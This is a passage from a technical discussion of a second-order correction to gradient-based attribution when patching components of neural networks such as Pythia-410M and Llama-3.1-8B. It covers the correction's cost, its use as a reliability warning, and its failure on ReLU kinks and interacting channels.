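The correction usually helps, but using a single step more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where δ was too large for a second-order estimate. With five steps, the correction needs about as much computation as integrated gradients with ten steps and has almost the same accuracy. Zhang and Wang compute integrated gradients separately for every head, which they estimate takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B.

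They also use the correction as a warning. Its size relative to the first-order estimate is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |∇M · δ|)

and a high value means that the gradient alone is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the parts. These included 89% of the parts with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged parts had errors that large. A researcher could use the score to choose which parts to patch directly.

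The method assumes that the output is smooth, which is reasonable for most transformers but not for a convolutional network with ReLUs. Between kinks, such a network's class score is linear, so H is zero and a single correction changes nothing. Several steps can still help because they sample the gradient beyond the kinks. In the max(a, b) example, five steps estimate the effect of removing a as 0.2. The gradient alone gives 1, and the true effect is 0.1.

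The correction also treats each part separately, so it can't detect substitutes even in a smooth network. Suppose the score is a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Both gradients and both corrections are 0, which correctly predicts that removing either channel alone has no effect. But removing both lowers the score by 1, entirely because of the second derivative with respect to a and b together. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that patching several parts at once adds such cross terms, but they don't compute them because doing so for all pairs would take too much computation. A single product Hδ would include all the cross terms for one chosen group of channels in the same layer, if δ covered the whole group. In a ReLU network, these terms are also zero between kinks. The direct test is to remove the group and run the network again.
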